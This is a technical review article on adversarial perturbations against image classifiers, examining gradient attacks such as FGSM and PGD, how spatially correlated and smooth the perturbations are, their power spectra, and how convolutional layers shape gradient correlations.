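# Spatial correlation in adversarial image perturbations and the effect of gradient smoothness on attack strength

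## Gradient attacks and the meanings of "smooth"

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err. Most research concerns image classifiers. An attacker alters a photograph with a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the wrong label. Attackers usually compute the pattern from the classifier's derivatives, so any regularity in how those derivatives vary across the image can carry over into the pattern.

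An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) uses Inception v3 as its main target, which takes 268,203 numbers per image. We write the list as a vector x with d entries and, for simplicity, call each entry a pixel. The loss L(x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The input gradient g contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, so gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as the value of pixel i increases.

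The attacker adds a perturbation δ whose size, measured by a chosen norm, may not exceed a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in δ, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so an ℓ2 budget lets one pixel change a lot if the others change little. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) associates it with attackers who prefer to change only a few pixels.

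Raw budgets in different norms are not comparable. If every pixel changes by ε∞, the perturbation has ℓ2 norm ε∞√d and ℓ1 norm ε∞d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) therefore sets the budget for an ℓp attack at ε∞d^(1/p). At the input size of Inception v3, changing every pixel by one grey level gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1 grey level and an ℓ2 norm of about 518.

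### The best small step

For a small perturbation the loss changes almost linearly:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The last term is the first-order gain, and the attacker chooses δ within the budget to maximize it. Under an ℓ2 budget ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂. Equality holds when δ points in the same direction as g and has norm ε, so the best perturbation is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, with gain ε‖g‖₂.

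Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. Each term gᵢδᵢ is therefore at most ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches when δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). The best perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), with gain ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ1 budget, the best perturbation instead puts all the change into the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|. Since a pixel cannot go beyond black or white, the ℓ1 attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* changes pixels to their limits in decreasing order of |gᵢ| until the budget is used up.

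For a row of four pixels with gradient g = (4, −2, 2, 1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the sign rule gives δ = (1, −1, 1, 1) and a gain of 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9. The comparable ℓ2 budget is √4 = 2, and ‖g‖₂ = √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, so the ℓ2 rule gives δ = (1.6, −0.8, 0.8, 0.4) and a gain of 2 × 5 = 10. The ℓ2 attack does slightly better because its budget also allows the sign pattern, which has ℓ2 norm 2. Both perturbations lower the second pixel and raise its neighbours, but the sign rule discards the gradient's magnitudes, so it changes the fourth pixel as much as the first even though the gradient there is a quarter as large. Correlations in sign(g) can therefore differ from correlations in g.

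Random noise of the same size typically changes the loss much less. If a coin toss decides the sign of each pixel's change, the expected change in the loss is zero, and its typical magnitude in the four-pixel example is 5. The gap widens with the number of pixels. When the gradient entries all have magnitude near m, the sign attack raises the loss by about εmd, while coin-toss noise typically moves it up or down by about εm√d. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial vulnerability by this accumulation, in which many changes, each too small to notice, add up because they all push the output the same way.

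Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the ℓ∞ rule applied once:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(g).

For logistic regression, which has a single linear layer, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. On a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM at ε = 0.25 (with pixel values between 0 and 1) raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, so FGSM only approximates the most damaging perturbation, but at the same budget it still made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

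Repeating the step with a fresh gradient each time deals with part of the curvature. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a version that takes many small sign steps and clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), with the update

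x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(g(x_t))),

where α is the step size and Π returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. The ℓ2 version steps along g/‖g‖₂ instead and shrinks δ whenever it grows too long. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better.

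Experiments are needed to tell how closely the first-order gain approximates the actual rise in loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the measured damage on average. But Mądry and colleagues found some successful perturbations with a negative g·δ, for which the gradient at the original image predicted a fall in the loss.

### Covariance, decay length and power spectrum

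Real perturbations are correlated from pixel to pixel. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) described this correlation with a covariance function, C(r), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*. They computed one perturbation per image, multiplied the values at pairs of pixels, and averaged the products over images and over all pairs at the same distance r to get C(r). Strictly, a covariance also requires subtracting the mean perturbation, but in their data the mean was small enough to ignore. C(0) is the variance at a single pixel, and C(r)/C(0) is the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

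Treating correlation as a function of distance alone assumes that neither position nor direction matters. Independence from position is called stationarity. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) repeat the usual argument that photographs are stationary because two neighbouring pixels should covary equally whether they lie on the left or the right of the picture. Perturbations may not be stationary, so the assumption should be checked for them.

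The decay length is the distance at which C(r) falls to 1/e (about 37%) of C(0). For the exponential form C(r) = C(0)·exp(−r/ζ), which Roth and colleagues used to generate artificial noise, the decay length is ζ. With ζ = 4, the correlation is 0.78 between adjacent pixels and 0.14 between pixels eight apart.

The power spectrum describes the same pattern in terms of waves. A Fourier transform expresses the pattern as a sum of sinusoids, each with a spatial frequency, which is how rapidly the intensity oscillates horizontally and vertically (Batterman and Woodward, 2025, *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*). The power at a frequency is the average squared amplitude of the sinusoid at that frequency. For stationary patterns, the spectrum is the Fourier transform of the covariance function, so each determines the other. *SFA* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses this relation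 to derive the covariance of an image model from a spectrum that falls with the square of frequency.

Both quantities describe only pairs of pixels. Torralba and Weiss point out that fractal noise can look nothing like photographs yet have a similar falling spectrum. Batterman and Woodward argue that distinguishing one class of image from another requires correlations among three or more pixels.

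A perturbation's pixels can be fully correlated without the perturbation being smooth. Suppose a row of four pixels has a fixed pattern, and a coin toss decides in each image whether to reverse all four signs. Every pixel then averages zero, and one pixel's value determines the other three. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) is smooth, with covariance 1, 1, 1, 1 at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 and all its power at frequency zero. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) is not smooth, because its covariance is 1, −1, 1, −1 at the same distances and all its power is at the highest frequency the row can hold.

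The decay length can miss this kind of dependence. In the alternating pattern, C(r) is already below C(0)/e at a distance of one pixel, although the dependence never weakens. Averaging over directions can hide even more. Roth and colleagues round distances to the nearest whole pixel, which puts a pixel's four side neighbours and four diagonal neighbours (distance 1.41) in the same bin. On a checkerboard, the side neighbours have covariance −1 and the diagonal ones +1, so that bin averages to zero. Roth and colleagues also computed the full covariance matrix, which keeps these covariances separate.

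### Three assumptions that share a name

Researchers who study attacks use "smooth" for at least three properties of the gradient or the loss. One is spatial smoothness, which means that nearby pixels in a single image have similar gradient values. Photographs vary slowly within objects, and Ilyas and colleagues propose that the gradient behaves similarly.

A second property is that a slight change in the image x changes the whole vector g only slightly, whatever g's spatial pattern. A loss with this property is called smooth. Ilyas and colleagues treat it separately from the first property and measure it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They found a similarity of about 0.9 between the values of g at successive steps of an attack on ImageNet photographs.

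The third is about shifted images. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) assume that moving a picture by up to ten pixels leaves the gradient almost unchanged. Even a one-pixel shift can exceed the perturbation budget, because it changes the pixels along a sharp edge by the edge's full contrast. As evidence, they shifted 1,000 images, ran them through four networks and found that the average loss changed gradually with the shift, but they did not compare the gradients.

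The omission matters because a stable loss does not guarantee a stable gradient. If T is the shift and L(Tx) = L(x) for every image x, then differentiating both sides gives g(Tx) = T g(x), so the gradient shifts with the image. The shifted gradient T g(x) matches g(x) only if g(x) has similar values at pixels a few places apart, which is the first assumption.

Four toy losses on a row of four pixels show that none of these properties implies another. Here, a shift moves each value one place to the right, except the last, which moves to the front.

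| Loss | Similar gradient at neighbouring pixels | Similar gradient at nearby images | Similar loss after a shift | Similar gradient after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ | no | yes | no | yes |
| ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²) | no | yes | yes | no |
| sin(1000(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| sin(1000(x₁ + 1.01x₂ + 1.02x₃ + 1.03x₄)) | yes | no | no | no |

The gradient of the first loss is (1, −1, 1, −1) at every image, so it is constant across images but changes sign between neighbouring pixels. In the second row, the gradient is the image itself. At (1, 0, 1, 0) it alternates between pixels, and shifting the image to (0, 1, 0, 1) rotates the gradient by 90 degrees without changing the loss. The third loss has the same gradient at all four pixels, but changing one pixel by about 0.003 reverses the gradient's direction. In the last row, neighbouring gradient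 values differ by only a few per cent, but shifting (1, 0, 0, 0) by one place changes the loss from 0.83 to −1.00.

### Measures of attack strength

The meaning of "strong" also depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can compute the model's gradient at will, so the natural measure of strength is the harm done at a fixed budget, measured by the loss reached or the share of images misclassified. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call the average rise in loss "adversarial damage", which equals the drop in accuracy if the loss counts errors. Comparisons are meaningful only when the budget and the model stay the same. On one ordinarily trained digit classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 32 levels out of 255, Roth and colleagues measured 89.1% accuracy under FGSM and 44.8% under PGD.

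An attacker who sees only a model's outputs has to estimate the gradient by submitting images, so the number of queries limits the attack. Ilyas and colleagues calculate that testing the pixels of Inception v3 one at a time would take 268,204 queries for a single gradient. They report the average number of queries per successful attack and the share of images on which the attack does not succeed within 10,000 queries.

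Comparing the attacks requires both the average number of queries and the failure rate. In their ℓ∞ tests, an earlier method averaged 1,735 queries and failed on 22.2% of images, while a method that reused gradient information from previous steps averaged 1,781 queries and failed on 11.6%. The second method's average is higher because it includes harder images that the first never solved. On the images where the earlier method succeeded, the second method averaged 1,214 queries.

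In a transfer attack, the attacker computes δ on a surrogate model and submits the perturbed image to a target model without using the target's gradient. The attack's strength is then the target's error rate. FGSM perturbations that Dong and colleagues computed on Inception v3 produced error rates between 2.1% and 19.9% on eight defended models. They also note that iterating the sign step makes an attack much more powerful against the surrogate but less effective against other models, so a high white-box score does not guarantee a high transfer score.

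## How correlated adversarial perturbations are, as measured

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, searched for the smallest distortion that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label. They ran the search 125 times for each of three classifiers, two trained on MNIST handwritten digits and one on ImageNet photographs. The distortions had heavy tails, meaning that a few pixels changed far more than a bell curve of the same variance would predict. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, averaged between 6.5 and 17.6. These tails depend on the attack. An FGSM perturbation has none, because it takes only the values ε and −ε.

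Tabacof and Valle then added random noise to the adversarial images and to the originals to see how easily the label changed. One kind of noise was Gaussian, with the distortion's mean and variance, and the other followed the distortion's own distribution of pixel values. Both were drawn independently for each pixel, so neither had any spatial correlation. On ImageNet the second kind, which was heavy-tailed, changed more labels than the Gaussian noise, while on the digits the two had similar effects. Because the distribution of single-pixel values can itself affect how often labels change, a test of spatial correlation has to hold it fixed. They did not run such a test, but named the role of spatial correlations as an important next step.

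*Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images* (Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues, 2020) uses "spatially correlated" in a different sense, to describe strongly altered pixels that sit together in one region of the image. Such a region can contain any mixture of positive and negative changes, so its existence implies nothing about the covariance C(r).

### Covariance on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues measured the covariance directly. They trained a convolutional network with nine hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels wide, and computed a perturbation for every test image with each of three attacks, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as locally linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

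In the perturbations from all three attacks, nearby pixels covaried but distant ones hardly did. The correlations decayed much faster with distance than those in the photographs. Roth and colleagues describe the decay length of the PGD perturbations as very short. They rescaled each covariance matrix to have a largest entry of 1, so the faster decay is not due to the perturbations being fainter than the photographs.

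FGSM and PGD gave almost identical matrices. This is limited evidence of a general pattern, since both attacks use the signs of the same network's gradients to choose their steps. DeepFool uses the gradient's magnitudes, and its perturbations differ in size from image to image, so the larger ones count for more in the average.

Colour channels also covaried. Roth and colleagues modelled artificial noise on the covariance of PGD perturbations, setting the covariance between two different channels to half that within one channel. A change to a pixel's red value thus tends to come with a change in the same direction to its green and blue values.

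They concluded that an ordinarily trained classifier gives too much weight to small local patterns and too little to large ones, and they designed a training penalty based on this idea. The measurement covers one small network on one dataset of tiny images. A short decay length also does not show whether adjacent pixels change in the same direction.

### Tile averaging on ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues tested directly whether neighbouring gradient values are alike. They divided the gradient into square tiles k pixels wide, replaced the values in each tile with their mean, and computed the cosine similarity between the tiled gradient and the original. Averaged over 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, the similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

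What counts as high depends on the tile size. Write ḡ for the tile-averaged gradient. The remainder g − ḡ sums to zero within each tile, so it is at right angles to ḡ, and therefore g·ḡ = ‖ḡ‖₂². The cosine similarity is then

g·ḡ / (‖g‖₂‖ḡ‖₂) = ‖ḡ‖₂ / ‖g‖₂,

and its square is the share of the gradient's energy that survives the averaging. If all pixels have mean zero and the same variance, this share is on average the mean correlation over all pairs of pixels in a tile, with each pixel's pairing with itself included. When pixels are independent, only the self-pairings contribute. There are k² of them among k⁴ pairs, so the share is 1/k² and the cosine similarity is about 1/k.

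The following values come from this formula, with ζ again the decay length.

| Pattern | Correlation of side neighbours | Cosine similarity with 2-pixel tiles | Cosine similarity with 6-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Exponential, ζ = 1 pixel | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Exponential, ζ = 4 pixels | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Checkerboard | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

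Ilyas and colleagues chose tiles six pixels wide for their query attack. If the decay length is one pixel, the similarity at that width is twice what independent pixels would give, although tiling loses almost nine tenths of the energy. A moderately high similarity can therefore occur with a short decay length. Unlike the decay length, the tile measurement also distinguishes neighboring pixels that agree from those that alternate in sign, since a checkerboard scores zero.

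A second measurement limits how smooth these gradients can be. For the same number of images, Ilyas and colleagues calculated how much of the gradient's energy the largest components hold when the gradient is expressed in single pixels, wavelets (localized wave patterns of several sizes) or principal components. No small set of components held most of the energy in any of the three descriptions. If broad, even patches dominated the gradient, a few coarse wavelets would hold most of its energy.

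### Smoothness under different norms

The norm of the budget also determines how much the largest gradient entries dominate the perturbation. For p > 1, the ℓp perturbation with the highest first-order gain has |δᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), as long as no pixel reaches black or white. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives the ℓ2 rule. At p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) gives a perturbation proportional to (16, −4, 4, 1). At p = 1.1 the exponent is 10, and nearly all the change goes into the first pixel.

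Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured how real perturbations change as p rises from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They used CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and datasets of flower photographs and German traffic signs. For each model, dataset and value of p, they chose the budget at which accuracy fell to a third of its value on clean images.

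For p > 1 they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW), an iterative attack that moves towards the best first-order perturbation within the budget and so needs no projection. AFW does not work at p = 1, so they used ℓ1-APGD there, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

They scored smoothness in three ways. Two of the scores rest on the idea that smoothing changes a smooth pattern little. If S_α(δ) is the perturbation after smoothing with strength α, the score is

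T(δ) = −∫ exp(−α) |S_α(δ) − δ| dα,

where values closer to zero mean a smoother perturbation. One version uses Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of α pixels, and the other a low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above a cutoff that falls as α grows. Duhme and colleagues used strengths from 1 to 10 in whole steps. Under the exponential weights, the one-pixel blur then carries 63% of the total weight, so the blur score mostly reflects fine detail.

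The third score measures how well each pixel can be predicted from its neighbours. Each neighbour's value and local slope give one prediction (a first-order Taylor approximation). The score is the negative ℓ2 norm of the difference between the average predictions and the actual values. The prediction is exact on a steady ramp. On a row that alternates between 1 and −1, with each slope calculated from the pixels on either side, the prediction is −1 wherever the true value is 1.

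The sparsity measures were the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, both of which are high when a few pixels hold most of the change. Averaged over models and datasets, smoothness rose with p and levelled off near p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, most steeply between p = 1.4 and p = 1.8, but it peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1.

Part of the irregularity near p = 1 comes from switching algorithms. ℓ1-APGD produced smoother and less sparse perturbations than AFW at p = 1.01, and for most models it altered a larger share of the pixels. One sentence in the paper describes the ℓ1-APGD perturbations as sparser, which conflicts with the count of altered pixels. Two attacks with almost the same norm can therefore produce perturbations with noticeably different structure.

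To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescaled each of the five scores from 0 to 1 and chose the p with the highest minimum score. The best p clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks. For transformers it was more often between 1.4 and 1.5 and varied more. Adversarial training generally raised the best p and increased its spread. For the transformer Swin-T v2, the average rose from 1.3 to 1.7. Adversarial training also made sparse attacks harder, and attacks with p near 1 had to alter almost the whole image against adversarially trained transformers. Duhme and colleagues recommend a p between 1.3 and 1.5.

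The three smoothness scores depend on the size of δ as well as its spatial correlation. Doubling δ doubles the distance between δ and its smoothed version, so all three scores double, whereas the two sparsity measures stay the same. Duhme and colleagues do not mention dividing δ by its size before scoring. Rescaling a whole curve to run from 0 to 1 does not remove the effect of size, because the size of δ can still change along the curve.

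When attacks are equally effective, their amplitude varies with p. To reach a first-order gain of 10 on the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1), the best perturbation needs an ℓ2 norm of 2.5 for p = 1, 2.1 for p = 1.5, and 2.0 for p = 2. The Taylor score is an ℓ2 distance, so this shrinkage would make it rise with p and then level off even if the correlation between pixels stayed the same. The formula for the other two scores does not specify a norm, so the effect of amplitude on them is harder to predict. How much of the measured rise comes from amplitude is unknown, but one could find out by dividing each δ by its ℓ2 norm, or by scoring a copy with its pixels shuffled, which has the same amplitude and sparsity but no spatial correlation.

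The choice of the best p is also limited because every score is rescaled to the same range, which gives a measure that barely changes with p as much influence as one that changes a lot. The interval from 1.3 to 1.5 therefore describes a trade-off within the tested range of p and does not show that those perturbations are smooth in absolute terms. The tested range also excludes ℓ∞ attacks such as FGSM.

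### Power spectra across datasets

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) removes the effect of amplitude from power spectra by taking the Fourier transform of each colour channel, averaging the power over all directions at each frequency, and dividing by the total. The result is the share of energy at each frequency, which doesn't depend on the perturbation's size.

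*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that white-box adversarial perturbations do not necessarily lie at high frequencies, contrary to the assumption behind several proposed defences that compress or blur images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Lopes and colleagues ran PGD on every test image and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the successful perturbations. The perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies for an ordinarily trained model, but were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs, for an adversarially trained one.

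An even spectrum is "high-frequency" only relative to photographs, which have most of their power at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues explicitly use "high" and "low" in this relative sense. A perfectly flat spectrum would mean no correlation between different pixels, which seems to conflict with the covariance that Roth and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible if the correlation is weak. For example, if adjacent pixels in a row have a correlation of 0.2 that decays exponentially with distance, the amplitude at the lowest frequency is only 1.5 times that at the highest, which is easy to overlook on a colour map.

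How correlated perturbations are depends heavily on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) computed the gradient of a model's largest output with respect to the perturbation during a PGD attack, and broke it down into the 64 cosine patterns of an 8 × 8 pixel block. With ordinary training, the gradient leaned towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and lay at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet. Adversarial training shifted the CIFAR-10 gradients towards lower frequencies and concentrated the ImageNet and TinyImageNet gradients further. The pattern also held for a second architecture and for ℓ2 attacks.

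Maiya and colleagues applied histogram equalization to their maps. This spreads the values evenly over the colour scale, so a small difference can look large. The maps therefore show the ranking of the frequencies better than the size of the differences between them. If the lean towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10 is modest, it would be consistent with the nearly even spectrum of Yin and colleagues.

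When attacks were confined to one frequency at a time, high-frequency attacks did the most damage to ordinary models on CIFAR-10, while low-frequency attacks did the most damage to adversarially trained ones. On the other two datasets, adversarial training made models more robust at all frequencies but did not reverse the trend in damage from low to high frequency.

Maiya and colleagues attributed the contrast between datasets to the datasets themselves rather than to their resolution. Resolution could matter because frequencies here count cycles per pixel. A detail that spans a tenth of the picture's width covers about 3 pixels in a 32-pixel image but 22 in a 224-pixel one, so its frequency is seven times as high in the smaller image. To test this explanation, they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and trained new models on them. The results stayed similar, although shrinking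 should have pushed the remaining detail towards higher frequencies.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that had been "flipped" so that low and high frequencies traded places, which changed the content but not the image size. The network's ℓ2 perturbations stayed concentrated at high frequencies throughout training, with hardly any energy at low ones, the reverse of the result with the original images. The number of pixels therefore cannot determine the dominant frequency.

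Results for ImageNet are less consistent than these experiments suggest. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) finds that ordinary ImageNet models are most sensitive at medium and high frequencies, and that the spectra of perturbations closely follow this sensitivity. Some of the disagreement with Maiya and colleagues may come from how they label frequencies. They number the 64 patterns along a zigzag path through the block and call 0 to 32 "low", which includes pattern 28, even though it changes sign at every pixel in one direction and is constant in the other.

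Architecture and attack matter too, even on a single dataset. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial CIFAR-10 images by frequency and fed them to transformers. Accuracy dropped even when only low and middle frequencies remained, unlike with convolutional networks. This experiment shows which frequencies of a perturbation cause harm, and these need not be the ones that contain most of its energy.

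*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image's compressed code, which a decoder network then turns back into pixels. The resulting perturbations have their power near frequency zero, while those from attacks that work directly on pixels extend to higher frequencies. The decoder imposes this smoothness, so the spectrum provides little evidence about the classifier's gradient. Yin and colleagues had warned that the statistics of adversarial perturbations always depend on how the attacker constructs them.

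Maiya and colleagues note that taking the sign of the gradient moves some low-frequency content to high frequencies. For example, the sign of a slow sine wave is a square wave, which has 81% of its power at the original frequency and the rest at higher ones. Taking signs also tends to weaken correlations. If two gradient values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5, their signs have a correlation of only 0.33. The gradients that Ilyas and colleagues averaged over tiles may therefore be smoother than FGSM perturbations computed from them.

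Other studies measure the perturbation relative to the image at each frequency, so their results also depend on the image's spectrum. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) expresses the change in amplitude as a percentage of the image's amplitude. If a photograph's amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency, a perturbation with a flat spectrum causes a percentage change 50 times as large at 100 cycles per image as at 2 cycles per image.

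*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) measures the cosine similarity between clean and attacked images in each wavelet band. Across three datasets, four networks and two attacks, the similarity was lowest in the high-frequency part of the low-frequency bands. A low similarity can result from a strong perturbation or from an image with little content in that band, so this agreement between datasets does not contradict Maiya and colleagues.

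### Short-range, locally similar and high-frequency at once

A perturbation can fit all three descriptions. For example, if its correlation falls as exp(−r) with a decay length of one pixel, pixels that share a side have a correlation of 0.37, so the perturbation is locally similar. Pixels five apart have a correlation below 0.01, so the correlation is also short-range.

Along a row of this pattern, the lowest frequency has 4.7 times the power of the highest, and 72% of the power is in the lower half of the spectrum. The pattern is therefore mildly low-frequency, but power falls far more steeply with frequency in photographs, so the pattern has a larger share of its power at high frequencies than a photograph does. If a photograph's power drops with the square of frequency in two dimensions, a 224-pixel row has more than 100 times as much power at one cycle per row as at the highest frequency.

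The three descriptions conflict if "high-frequency" means that most of the power lies near pixel-to-pixel alternation. The correlation between adjacent pixels in a row is the power-weighted average of cos(2πf) over the spectrum, where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. The cosine is positive below a quarter of a cycle per pixel and negative above it. If most of the power is near the maximum frequency of half a cycle per pixel, adjacent pixels tend to have opposite signs, and tile averaging would remove most of the gradient.

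The same distance in pixels also covers a different fraction of the image depending on the image's size. A decay length of two pixels is a sixteenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of the width of the input to Inception v3. A decay length measured on one therefore cannot be used to estimate the other.

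## How a network's layers correlate the gradient across pixels

Backpropagation starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, back to the pixels. At each layer, it converts the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs, called the incoming signal below, into the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs. Each conversion can make neighbouring gradient values more alike, less alike or systematically opposite.

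### Shared terms in a convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over its input, and each output is a weighted sum of the values in one window. On a row of pixels, the filter [k₀, k₁, k₂] gives

z_j = k₀x_j + k₁x_{j+1} + k₂x_{j+2}.

Pixel i lies in three windows, so it affects z_i, z_{i−1} and z_{i−2}. If s_j is the incoming signal at output j, the chain rule gives pixel i and its right-hand neighbour these gradients:

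g_i = k₀s_i + k₁s_{i−1} + k₂s_{i−2}

g_{i+1} = k₀s_{i+1} + k₁s_i + k₂s_{i−1}

Both contain s_i and s_{i−1}. Suppose that the signals have mean zero, variance σ² and no correlation with one another. The product of two different signals then averages zero, so only the shared signals contribute to the covariance, which is σ²(k₀k₁ + k₁k₂). At any distance r, the same argument gives

C(r) = σ² Σ_m k_m k_{m+r}.

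The sum is the filter's autocorrelation. Its value at distance r is the sum of the products of the overlapping weights when a copy of the filter is shifted by r pixels. For [1, 2, 1], this is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 at distance zero, 2 + 2 = 4 at one pixel and 1 at two pixels, so adjacent gradient values have a correlation of 4/6 = 0.67. The table compares this filter with two others, for σ² = 1.

| Filter | Correlation at 1 pixel | Correlation at 2 pixels | Power at frequency zero | Power at the highest frequency |
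|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 1] | 0.67 | 0.17 | 16 | 0 |
| [1, −1] | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| [1, −2, 1] | −0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 16 |

The filters [1, 2, 1] and [1, −2, 1] have the same width and overlap and differ only in the sign of the middle weight, but the first produces a smooth gradient and the second a gradient that tends to alternate in sign. Neighbouring values are therefore correlated because the windows overlap, and the weights determine whether that correlation is positive or negative. The window's width also limits the strength of the correlation. If the signals are uncorrelated, the correlation between neighbours cannot exceed 0.71 in magnitude for a three-pixel filter, or 0.92 for a seven-pixel filter.

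A real layer has many filters, and each pixel's gradient is the sum of their contributions. If the signals from different filters are uncorrelated, their autocorrelations add, weighted by the variance of each signal. A smoothing filter can then cancel a differencing one. With equally strong signals, [1, 2, 1] and [1, −2, 1] together give a covariance of 4 − 4 = 0 between neighbours. In an untrained layer whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, the products k_m k_{m+r} average out across filters for every r above zero. Such a layer adds almost no correlation if it has many filters, even though it has as much overlap as a trained one. The summed gradient therefore tends to be smooth or alternating only if the filters share a structure, which training can produce.

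The same calculation applies to colour. A filter has separate weights for red, green and blue, and the covariance between the red and green gradients at one pixel is σ² times the sum of the products of the red and green weights. Filters that respond to brightness give the three colours similar weights, which makes this sum positive. A positive sum would produce the positive covariance between colour channels that Roth and colleagues found in PGD perturbations.

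### From one layer to many

Passing a signal back through two convolutions is the same as passing it through one wider filter, the convolution of the two. Two layers of [1, 2, 1] act like [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], which gives correlations of 0.80, 0.40, 0.11 and 0.01 at distances of one to four pixels. The second layer doubles the range from two pixels to four and raises the correlation between neighbours. Two layers of [1, −2, 1] also reach four pixels, with correlations of −0.80, 0.40, −0.11 and 0.01. In the frequency description, each filter multiplies the power spectrum by its own response. If the filter nearest the image is [1, 2, 1], it removes the highest frequency completely, whatever the deeper layers contribute.

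The activation functions between convolutions can weaken this correlation. The most common, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero. In the backward pass it acts as a gate that passes the signal where the unit's input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. If the gates are independent of a mean-zero signal, they multiply the correlation between two positions by the probability that both gates are open divided by the probability that a given one is open. The correlation therefore halves if each gate is open half the time independently of its neighbours, and stays the same if neighbouring gates always open and close together. Because such gates only multiply the existing correlation, they cannot create any in an uncorrelated signal of this kind.

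The gradient at the top of the network may be perfectly smooth. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, averages its last feature map over all positions before classifying the image, so every position in a channel of that map receives the same gradient. The gates and downsampling layers then break up this smoothness as the gradient travels towards the image. This is one reason why the range of correlation that the filters allow is only an upper limit. Roth and colleagues measured a very short decay length in a network with nine hidden layers, although nine layers of overlapping windows could in principle connect pixels much farther apart.

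### Grids left by downsampling

Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps along the way. One method is to move the filter two pixels at a time, which is called a stride of 2. On a row of pixels, the output becomes z_j = k₀x_{2j} + k₁x_{2j+1} + k₂x_{2j+2}, and the gradients are

g_{2j} = k₀s_j + k₂s_{j−1} and g_{2j+1} = k₁s_j.

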